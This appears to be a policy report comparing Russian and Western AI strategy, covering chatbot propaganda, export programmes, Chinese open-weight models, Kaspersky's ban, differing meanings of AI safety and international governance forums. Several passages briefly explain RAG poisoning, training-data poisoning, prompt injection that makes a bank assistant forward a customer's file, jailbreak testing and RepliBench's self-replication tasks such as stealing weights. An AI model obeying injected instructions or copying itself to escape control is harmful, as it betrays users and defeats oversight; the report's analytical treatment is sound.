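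OpenAI could stop both campaigns because the operators used its hosted models instead of running an open-weight model themselves. Cleaner training data would not have stopped either campaign.

The two problems can still make each other worse. Demos warns of "RAG poisoning", in which somebody puts false material on a respectable-looking site so that chatbots with web search will treat it as reliable. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of documents the system looks up.) A fake institute with a website full of scholarly articles would work well for this, and a chatbot could write many of the articles.

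### Do biased answers change opinions?

These audits show what chatbots write, but none measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. A reader might ignore a biased answer, check it elsewhere or already agree with it.

The answers could matter. Waight and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which language models persuaded people. They also took real questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and again got more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, so some people who ask chatbots about politics probably receive slanted answers. But a model that argues a case may be more persuasive than one slanted sentence in a long reply.

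Alyukov and colleagues note that evidence from real use is limited, and want AI companies to release summary data on how people use their chatbots. They add that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so alarm in the West may help them.

The effect inside Russia is even harder to isolate. Alice reaches far more Russians than the Pravda network reaches Europeans, and its answers on the war were much more one-sided in Samokhodskyi's test. But its users also hear the official version from television, newspapers and schools. To find out what the chatbot adds, researchers would have to assign people at random to Alice or a less censored model, then compare their opinions weeks later. Running this experiment in Russia would be risky, but researchers could try it with Russian speakers in Germany or Israel.

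## How far do Western AI strategies respond to Russia?

Western AI strategies respond to Russia much less than Russia's strategy responds to the West. The American strategy is mostly about China, and the EU's is mostly about dependence on American companies. Russia appears in Western policy mainly as a military, cyber and influence threat. This threat affects what Western armies buy, but has little effect on how many data centres Western countries build or which models they train.

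### What Western governments say about Russia and China

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies but none on Russia. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's focus as American supremacy in the race with China. This fits Clancy and Naugle's model, in which an arms race may begin once a government bases its decisions on how powerful a rival's AI is compared with its own. Of the two countries, only China has models close enough to American ones to have that effect.

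NATO's *Strategic Concept* (2022) calls Russia the most significant and direct threat to members' security. The alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024, aiming to adopt AI faster and to protect members against hostile uses of it, such as disinformation. In 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse battlefield data, from the American company Palantir. The Russian threat probably led to this spending on AI, which also made NATO more dependent on an American supplier.

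The United Kingdom deals with Russia and with AI investment in separate documents. Its *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) describes Russia as an immediate and pressing threat and proposes a digital network linking sensors and weapons by 2027. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which is about economic growth, proposes expanding public computing for research twentyfold by 2030 and creating a unit to support British AI companies. The government later set aside up to £500 million for the unit. In September 2025, American technology companies promised £31 billion, so British AI will continue to rely heavily on American money and equipment.

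### Selling American AI to allies

The Biden administration tried to protect the American lead mainly by restricting chip exports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the Trump administration has shifted toward promoting American AI abroad. Trump's AI Action Plan offers American AI "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", as quoted by the news site MeriTalk. According to a passage in PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, turning these countries away would be "an unforced error" that would send them to rivals.

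The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announced a programme to sell "full-stack" AI packages abroad. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each group of companies must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States, though the Commerce Department can accept less. A package built on Nvidia chips from Taiwan might fall short of that share, so the American programme still depends on allies.

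No member or subcontractor may come from a "country of concern", and a package may not include an open-weight model developed by a company from such a country. The 2026 defence act that defines the term lists Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Excluding Russia changes little, because an American company has no obvious reason to sell Russia's GigaChat. The rule matters more for the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, which are good, free and already popular with American developers.

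In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the models or most of the hardware in an American package, but only for its own country. For example, a French developer's model could be part of a package for France but not one for Morocco. This is a limited concession to governments that want a national model.

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the American SI Exports programme by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November for diplomatic help and faster export reviews. The programme now uses the term "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".

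The largest deals are far bigger than anything Russia can afford. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to export tens of billions of dollars in advanced chips. That is at least eight times what all Russian companies combined had to spend on AI hardware in 2026, though the deliveries may take several years.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the US government should use the programme as a foreign policy tool and stop approving deals that companies would make anyway. Subsidising a sale wins the government no influence if the buyer had already chosen American chips.

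*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that Washington also announced new plans in late June for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The US order restricting Anthropic's models was still in force at the time.

### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Garbarino's Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's committee on China examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the companies used the models for customer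 assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think models will be harder to remove, because a developer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

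They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. They argue that low prices are part of a state-backed plan to make other countries dependent. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

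The report makes 12 recommendations, including that the government support American open-weight models, require companies to list the AI components in their products, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These are proposals, so Airbnb can still legally use Qwen.

The comparison with Huawei works well for the cost of removal but less well for control. Huawei's equipment needs updates from its maker, whereas Alibaba cannot switch off a model that runs on an American company's own server or read the data it handles. The chairs are right to worry that a downloaded model could contain biases or hidden weaknesses that tests miss. They also warn that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks by itself, but this is a better argument for stronger defences than for a ban, because attackers can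 download the model whatever federal contractors use.

There is more agreement on building an American alternative. In an August industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and others argued that open-weight models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that both the American and Chinese action plans call for open models, which have become a source of influence for each country.

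This debate is not about Russian models. But American companies choose Qwen for the same reasons T-Bank did, and the US and Russian governments both worry that their own developers cannot match it at its price.

### Europe's plans to depend less on America

The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order that took Anthropic's models offline. The aim was to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology, according to Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the main sums:

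| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | An additional €120 billion | Not given |
| Data centres | €200 billion | By 2036 |
| Cloud, AI and gigafactories | €100 billion | Not given |
| Open-source software | €2 billion | Seven years |

Most of these are sums the Commission hopes to raise, largely from investors. "Gigafactories" are large computing centres for training AI. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). That is about €4.3 billion each. The Commission's earlier plans called for around 100,000 advanced chips per site, which would cost $3 billion at $30,000 per chip. More than half the money could therefore go to Nvidia or another American chip designer.

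Europe cannot easily avoid depending on foreign chips. The Next Web's *EU tech sovereignty package* reports that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. More than €52 billion in public and private commitments has hardly changed the EU's share of production. An AI gigafactory, which is a large data centre for AI, would still protect European users from a foreign cloud company closing their accounts, even if it ran on imported chips.

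The EU spends far less on public models. OpenEuroLLM, a project of about 20 research institutes, companies and computing centres, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million to build open models in all the EU's official languages. The Latvian company Tilde trained its own open model, TildeOpen, on a European supercomputer after winning a Commission competition. Tilde filtered the Pravda network out of the training text, one of the few cases in which Russia directly influenced how a European model was built.

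The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and would give public bodies criteria for judging whether the cloud services they buy are safe enough from foreign control (WSGR Data Advisor, *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud*, 2026). European companies would have an advantage in the most sensitive contracts. For example, a defence ministry might have to turn down an American cloud provider that a town library could still use.

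The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (2026) notes that the proposal has no explicit "Buy European" rule, because the Commission wanted to avoid American retaliation. CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, worries that loopholes will let the big American providers carry on as before, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the law, so it may still change.

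The best evidence on European motives is a set of 22 cases of public bodies switching away from dominant software, collected by Sarkar (2026) in *Searching for European Alternatives*. Public bodies cited digital sovereignty in only one of the 15 cases before 2020, and cost in most of them. They cited sovereignty in six of the seven cases since then, and Copenhagen and Aarhus also mentioned uncertainty under the American administration when they announced their move in 2025. No public body gave Russia as a reason in any of the 22 cases.

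Sarkar chose prominent cases, so these numbers don't show how common each motive is across Europe. Russia also had an indirect influence, because the war in Ukraine helped make Europeans more wary of depending on other countries in general, although the software they are replacing is American.

### The American ban on Kaspersky

The clearest case of a Western state removing a Russian supplier is the US ban on Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky products, and Congress then wrote the ban into law. Private customers could still buy them until 20 July 2024, when a Commerce Department ban on new US sales, issued that June, took effect. Updates had to stop on 29 September, but customers could legally keep using the software at their own risk.

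The department argued that Russian law could force Kaspersky to cooperate with the government. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and its maker could install malicious code or withhold an important update. The department based its decision on what Kaspersky could do and did not have to prove that the company had done any of it. Kaspersky replied that the concerns were theoretical and that it had offered to let an independent party check its products.

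The way Kaspersky left the United States supported the department's point about control. In September 2024, many American customers found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself and installed another company's antivirus, UltraAV, without their approval. Kaspersky said it wanted to keep them protected, but a supplier that can replace its own program this way could also install harmful software.

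Putin's fears of a cut-off and of covert use closely match the Commerce Department's worries about withheld updates and malicious code. Western suppliers left Russia in 2022, so Russia has better evidence for its fear of a cut-off. The US has the stronger argument on spying, because SORM gives Russian companies less chance to object than American providers have.

Putin's third argument, that foreign models change people's values, appears in the House chairs' report, which warns that a company using an AI model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". The argument played no part in the Kaspersky decision.

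### Are Russia and the West now pursuing the same policy?

Their methods look increasingly similar, but their policies differ in how much they let customers decide and how much they control a model's output.

| | Russia | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Replace suppliers that left or might leave | Depend less on American and Asian technology | Stay ahead of China and supply other countries |
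| Whose choice the rules limit | State bodies, and possibly hospitals, schools and operators of critical infrastructure | Public bodies, mainly in sensitive contracts | Kaspersky's customers now; federal contractors and some infrastructure operators if Congress adopts the House proposals |
| Political test for models | Needed for sovereign or national status | Not part of the cloud proposal | Only for language models that federal agencies buy |

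Similar language and policies support the case that Western and Russian AI strategies are alike. Von der Leyen said the EU "cannot afford to depend on others" for essential technology, and Putin had said almost the same about "critical dependence" seven months earlier. All three governments use public purchasing to help domestic suppliers, and all judge a supplier partly by who owns it. Russia's digital ministry wants sensitive infrastructure to use registered Russian models, and the House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of such infrastructure.

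Western governments also care about the content that AI models produce. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The EU has banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik since March 2022. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4 upset South Koreans by calling the ownership of the Dokdo islands disputed, which encouraged efforts to build a Korean model. The paper also cites critics who warn that governments often use "digital sovereignty" to disguise a desire for more control.

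The United States, the EU and Russia describe their AI aims in similar language, but the aims differ. The United States is trying to be the supplier that others depend on, and the EU's policy is partly a reaction to American success. Russia would also like to sell models abroad, but its main problem is replacing what it has lost.

Western governments also face stronger checks. RT's French branch challenged the EU ban in court and lost in July 2022, but the EU had to justify the ban to judges. The cloud proposal needs agreement from a parliament and 27 governments with different interests. Russia's parliament, by contrast, left the main decisions on AI to the government.

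The difference is greatest on speech. Officials could abuse Trump's order by deciding that answers they dislike are not neutral. But the order covers only what federal agencies buy, so an American hospital can choose a model that the administration considers biased. Under the Russian ministry's proposal, a hospital would need a model that had passed the state's check on "traditional values". Russia also prosecutes people for what they say about the war, so a developer there has much more to fear from an answer that officials dislike.

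The claim that both sides have the same policy is therefore correct for procurement but not for speech. Russia has not yet decided which systems to reserve for Russian models, and its choice will partly determine how similar the procurement rules become. If it reserves only government information systems, its rules will resemble the EU's plans for sensitive contracts. If it also includes schools, hospitals and private infrastructure operators, the nearest Western equivalent will be the House chairs' proposal, which would exclude Chinese models but still let an American power company choose a French one.

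## Do Western states and Russia mean the same thing by AI safety?

Western states and Russia only partly agree on what AI safety means. Both worry about cyberattacks that use AI, infrastructure failures and systems that escape human control. Western researchers concentrate on what a powerful model could do, or help someone do, such as make a weapon. Russian officials talk more about protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting the state and its values from foreign AI. The gap narrowed in 2025, when the British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

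### One Russian word for two English ones

In English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from people who intend harm. The Russian word *bezopasnost* covers both. It means "security" in the FSB's full name and "safety" in the Russian term for road safety.

The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security", which makes official texts hard to translate. Russia's 2026 AI law lists it as a principle, next to technological independence and traditional values. If a translator chooses "safety", the law seems to be about faulty models, but "security" suggests hackers and foreign spies. The *bezopasnost* principle in Russia's 2019 AI strategy covers both meanings, since it rules out using AI to harm people deliberately and calls for reducing other risks.

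Context sometimes shows whether *bezopasnost* means "safety" or "security". In a speech on 1 October 2026 to the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, Putin asked how states that rely on digital technology can guarantee their *bezopasnost* and identity without cutting themselves off from progress elsewhere. He was talking about sovereignty, so "security" is clearly the right translation.

Putin's remark at AI Journey on 26 November is less clear. A one-line RIA Novosti news flash reported him as saying that Russia must itself control the *bezopasnost*, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. He actually said Russia must "determine the requirements" for them, which is milder, because a standards body can set requirements without approving each model. "Safety" fits better than "security" next to "quality and behaviour", but in the same speech he also warned about outsiders switching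 systems off.

Language does not explain the difference in policy. German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, yet Germany applies the same EU rules on AI as English-speaking Ireland. Russian engineers can distinguish the two by writing "information *bezopasnost*" for protection against hackers and "functional *bezopasnost*" for protection against malfunctions. The ambiguity matters more in diplomacy, because two governments can endorse the same sentence about AI safety with different dangers in mind.

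### What Western researchers test for

The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States created one soon afterwards within its national standards agency, NIST. Both test advanced models, sometimes before release, but generally depend on developers volunteering access.

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, researchers can give beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. One group uses the model and the other uses only ordinary sources such as the internet. The result is the difference in their success rates:

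uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 26% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second, an uplift of 6 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 17 points, too large to show whether the model had helped. Reducing it to 6 points would take about 400 people in each group. Trials of this size are slow and expensive, so testers often rely on written questions, which are a weaker guide to what someone could do in a laboratory.

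In other tests, people try to get around a model's safeguards with jailbreaks and record how often it gives a harmful answer. These tests are most useful for hosted models, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

Research on loss of control studies whether a model could act against its developers' wishes and keep people from stopping it. In April 2025 the British institute published RepliBench, which breaks self-copying into smaller tasks, such as renting a server, stealing a model's weights and passing an identity check. With ten attempts at each task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then. RepliBench tests only whether a model can copy itself when told to, so it doesn't show whether a model would try to do so on its own.

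The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice from July 2025 lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that, and training Yandex's new model took about 3%. By this measure, Russian developers have less to test than American ones, but compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities because newer methods get more out of each operation.

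### The renaming of the British and American institutes

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. The natural Russian translation of both names is *Institut bezopasnosti*, so the change does not show in Russian.

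The British institute's priorities changed less than its new name might suggest. Weapons and cyberattacks were already among its main subjects, and it released RepliBench two months after the renaming. It did, however, give less attention to bias and discrimination.

The American change was sharper. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Yet most of the center's new tasks concern national security, including testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and examining rivals' models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence. The announcement did not emphasise the risk of losing control of AI.

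In the center's September 2025 evaluation, for example, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. These results suited the center's parent department, which promotes American AI abroad, but researchers elsewhere can download DeepSeek's models and repeat much of the work.

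With the last of these measurements, the US comes closer to Russia's position, because it treats the political content of a foreign model's answers as a security problem. However, the center only published a comparison, and a low score does not stop an American company from using DeepSeek.

### Russia's ethics code and "trusted AI"

Sber, Yandex and other Russian organisations signed a code of AI ethics in Moscow in October 2021. It is voluntary and covers only civilian AI. Under the code, people remain responsible for what AI systems do, developers should avoid discrimination, and users should know when they are talking to a machine.

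The code also covers systems that improve themselves. It recommends that developers work together to identify possible routes to "strong" AI (systems with broad, human-like abilities) and prevent its dangers, and it puts the use of such systems under state control. Loss of control was therefore a recognised concern in Russia a year before ChatGPT appeared. The British institute tests models for evidence of the danger, whereas the Russian code mainly makes the state responsible for it.

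Russian officials more often speak of "trusted AI". The 2024 version of the national strategy defines trusted technologies as ones that meet *bezopasnost* standards, follow ethical principles, and do no harm to people or to the interests of society and the state. This definition is broader than the usual Western idea of a safe model, because a model could fail it by giving a truthful answer that officials see as harming the interests of the state.

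In research, "trusted AI" has a narrower and more technical meaning. The Institute for System Programming, which is due to test models under the 2026 law, opened a centre for trusted AI in 2021. The centre's work includes defending AI against attacks and checking widely used machine-learning software for flaws. In 2024 the institute joined Russia's Academy of Cryptography and others in a consortium on the *bezopasnost* of AI. The cryptographers' involvement suggests that the consortium's starting point was information security.

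AI systems in Russia and the West face the same attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to the training data. A medical model might then learn to overlook tumours in scans that carry a certain mark. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email. If an AI assistant at a bank reads the email, it might follow the instructions and forward a customer's file. A model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities can still be vulnerable to either attack.

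The final AI law contains little of this and leaves out the March draft's "trusted" models. bne IntelliNews reports that Kasperskaya's criticism of the law covered AI's trustworthiness as well as its security.

### What Putin and Shoitov asked for in 2026

Some warnings in Putin's recent speeches resemble those a Western institute might give. At Valdai he said AI had already been recorded making decisions by its own judgement, in both civilian and military use, though he gave no example. At AI Journey he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can multiply the effects of human mistakes and malicious acts if given unlimited access to information systems. He also called for human control over agents' actions.

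Putin was most specific about cyberattacks. He said that AI incidents had multiplied around the world and that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in attacks using AI. Digital minister Maksut Shadayev had used the same phrase and explained that AI makes software flaws much easier to find. The explanation is plausible, but Russia is also at war, so a rise in attacks on its systems may have other causes.

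Putin called for effective protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses. He immediately added that Russia should avoid excessive bans and not try to block AI. American officials similarly balance security and growth.

Russian state media also carry starker warnings. RT's *IT-эксперт Зыков* (2026) reports that Vladimir Zykov, an IT specialist, thinks AI could escape control and build a network of infected devices for cyberattacks. This is one expert's opinion, but a state broadcaster was willing to publish it.

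Russian officials also treat a model's influence on opinion as a danger to the state. In November 2025, Putin said language models could sway the views of entire nations, Bryanski reported. At Valdai, he cited experts' fears that algorithms tuned to somebody's interests could erase individuality. He said such "digital totalitarianism" would be as inhumane as past totalitarian societies. He did not apply the warning to Russia's own plans to check models' values.

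In April 2026, Deputy Minister Shoitov called for censoring both questions and answers, which shows what this concern could mean for developers. The Atlantic Council does not report which questions he wanted to block.

Western companies use the same technique. Anthropic, for example, filters both questions and answers to block help with biological weapons. An input filter could work in much the same way whether it blocked a request for instructions on growing a pathogen or a question about the killings in Bucha. Western and Russian filters differ in who chooses the forbidden subjects and whether anyone can challenge that choice. Given Russia's speech laws, filters required by the state would probably block political questions as well as requests for help with weapons.

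### Do Russian developers test for dangerous capabilities?

It is unclear whether any Russian body tests models for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Under the draft rules for the 2026 law, the Institute for System Programming would check whether a model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context". Neither check obviously covers whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or could copy itself to another server. The security agencies must also approve each model and could run such tests in secret, as some Western agencies do.

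Sber has released a catalogue of cybersecurity threats to AI systems, and Yandex has issued guidance on securing AI agents and pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI products. MERA, the collection of Russian-language tests that T-Bank used, includes sets on ethics, hate speech and harmless answers. Together, these measures show whether a model is polite and hard to hack, but reveal little about what a skilled attacker could do with it. It is unclear whether Sber and Yandex also run tests like those of the British institute and, if so, whether they publish the results.

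### Comparing the risks

| Risk | Western approach | Russian approach | Do interests overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | The British and American institutes test for it, and the EU code lists it | A priority for Putin and Shadayev | Yes, though each side suspects the other of attacks |
| Biological misuse | The British and American institutes test for it, and the EU code lists it | The ethics code has a general duty to avoid harm; specific tests are unknown | Yes |
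| Loss of human control | British tests and the EU code; less prominent in the American center's tasks | The ethics code and Putin's remarks on agents; specific tests are unknown | Yes |
| Failures in infrastructure | The EU's AI Act treats some of these systems as high-risk | A priority for Putin | Yes |
| Attacks on AI systems | Tests of jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Central to research on "trusted AI" | Partly, because defences are shared but weaknesses are secret |
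| Foreign control of a model | The American center looks for hidden weaknesses in rivals' models | Central to the policy on sovereign models | No, because each side sees the other as the threat |
| Political content | The American center measures Chinese propaganda; the British institute does not focus on speech | A compulsory values check for models with official status | No |

Western and Russian concerns about AI safety overlap most on biological misuse, since an epidemic would spread to both sides whoever started it. Sharing test results is still risky, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. Governments could more safely share methods, such as how to run a fair trial with beginners, or warnings that a particular open-weight model is dangerous.

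Preventing cyberattacks is harder to cooperate on. A test that shows which software flaws a model can find can help fix those flaws or break into a rival's power grid. Russia and Western states both want to protect their own infrastructure, but their intelligence services also want ways into the other side's.

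## Which states take part in AI safety talks, and how do they divide?

Russia takes part in AI talks at the United Nations (UN) and in a new organisation led by China. It missed the first three international AI summits and is not in the network through which Western safety institutes share their work, mostly because Western governments kept it out. The United States has rejected texts that the EU and China both supported, so the other states do not form two neat blocs.

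### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU agreed that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that they should study the risks together. The United States, China and Ukraine signed, but Britain had not invited Russia.

China signed the declaration but was not in the smaller group that met on the second day, when Britain gathered ten countries and the EU to agree with leading companies that governments should help test new models. Most members of this group later formed the network of safety institutes.

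At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU backed a broader statement by ministers. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set. One of the companies, Zhipu, was Chinese, and none was Russian.

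The United States and China switched roles at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India but not Russia, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech. The United Kingdom also refused, complaining that the statement did not sufficiently address global governance and national security.

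New Delhi hosted the largest of the four summits in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration, including the United States, China and, reportedly, Russia. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI but could endorse the declaration because it created no governing authority.

Russia's record probably has more to do with the hosts' relations with Moscow than with the subject of the talks. Britain, France and South Korea had all imposed sanctions on Russia, but India had not. It is unclear whether France or South Korea considered inviting Russia. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in 2027, is neutral but has adopted most of the EU's sanctions, so whether it invites Russia will be a good test of this explanation.

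### The network of safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither Russia nor China was a member. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the United Kingdom and the United States had already done with their own institutes. They now call it a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science.

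The members try to make their tests comparable. If a British laboratory and a Japanese one get different results for the same model, the cause might be the model, the language of the questions or how each laboratory scored the answers. In their first joint exercise, the members tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts when summarising a document. A laboratory in Moscow could have downloaded the same model and run the same tests, but it could not have discussed the results with the members.

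Russia would fit poorly as a member even in peacetime, because it has no public counterpart to the British institute. The nearest candidate is the Institute for System Programming, which runs compliance checks.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Russia joined it in 1996. On 15 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was leaving, and the next day the other members expelled it.

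Russia was still a member when the committee preparing for an AI treaty finished its work in December 2021. It lost its seat a few weeks before the committee that drafted the treaty first met in April 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan and other countries outside Europe took part in the drafting.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives them some choice in how to deal with risks from private companies. It exempts activities that protect national security and does not cover defence. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention takes effect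 after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

Expulsion does not by itself bar Russia from the Council's treaties, and Russia is still a party to the data protection convention. But a country that did not help negotiate the AI convention can join only by invitation, after the treaty takes effect, and every existing party has to agree, so one European government could keep Russia out.

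Membership would probably have changed little inside Russia, since the national security exemption would cover much of what the FSB does with data. Russians lost more from the expulsion itself, because they can no longer bring complaints about new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Russia's phone interception in 2015.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Russia was left out of the Bletchley talks, but it cannot be excluded from the UN General Assembly, where interest in AI has grown quickly. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. In 2026, more delegations mentioned AI than climate change.

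The UN's two main AI bodies date from August 2025, when the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance (United Nations press release, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel has 40 members and reports once a year on the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The Dialogue is a regular meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Neither body can give orders to countries or companies.

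The idea came from the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement of September 2024. Russia had tried at the last minute to add a clause against interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. Russia did not boycott the new bodies, however. In December 2025 its Foreign Ministry singled them out for special attention, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). The ministry aimed to reduce digital inequality, protect the security of states and promote Russian AI in developing countries. Promoting Russian AI there would also help Sber find customers.

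The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries get the skills, computers and institutions they need) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN agency for digital technologies. This difference affects safety talks because a minister whose country has hardly any GPUs may see rogue superintelligence as a problem for other countries.

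In Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, technology transfer and new sources of voluntary funding. It also wanted the UN to be the main forum and to respect national sovereignty. It endorsed human oversight and safeguards against bias, but argued that poorer countries need practical help to apply them.

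The EU put more weight on evidence and rights. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement on behalf of all EU members, the Commission official Roberto Viola wanted the panel to work free of outside pressure and cited the EU's rules as useful experience. In the same speech on cooperation, he promoted Europe's plans for a "sovereign AI ecosystem" that would depend less on others.

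Russia's contribution is harder to describe because the clearest public statement comes from an academic. Anna Abramova, who attended as director of the AI Centre at MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university, welcomed the UN's role and hoped that "technological equality among states" would extend to seats in the UN's AI bodies. This is close to the Group of 77's position. The United States had already objected to both the panel and the Dialogue in February.

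### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly would probably have approved the panel's members without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

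The support was wide but not universal. The UN has 193 members, so the number that did not vote was:

193 − 117 − 2 − 2 = 72

Delegations miss votes for many reasons, including losing the right to vote over unpaid dues. The 117 countries make up 98% of those that voted yes or no, but only 61% of the membership.

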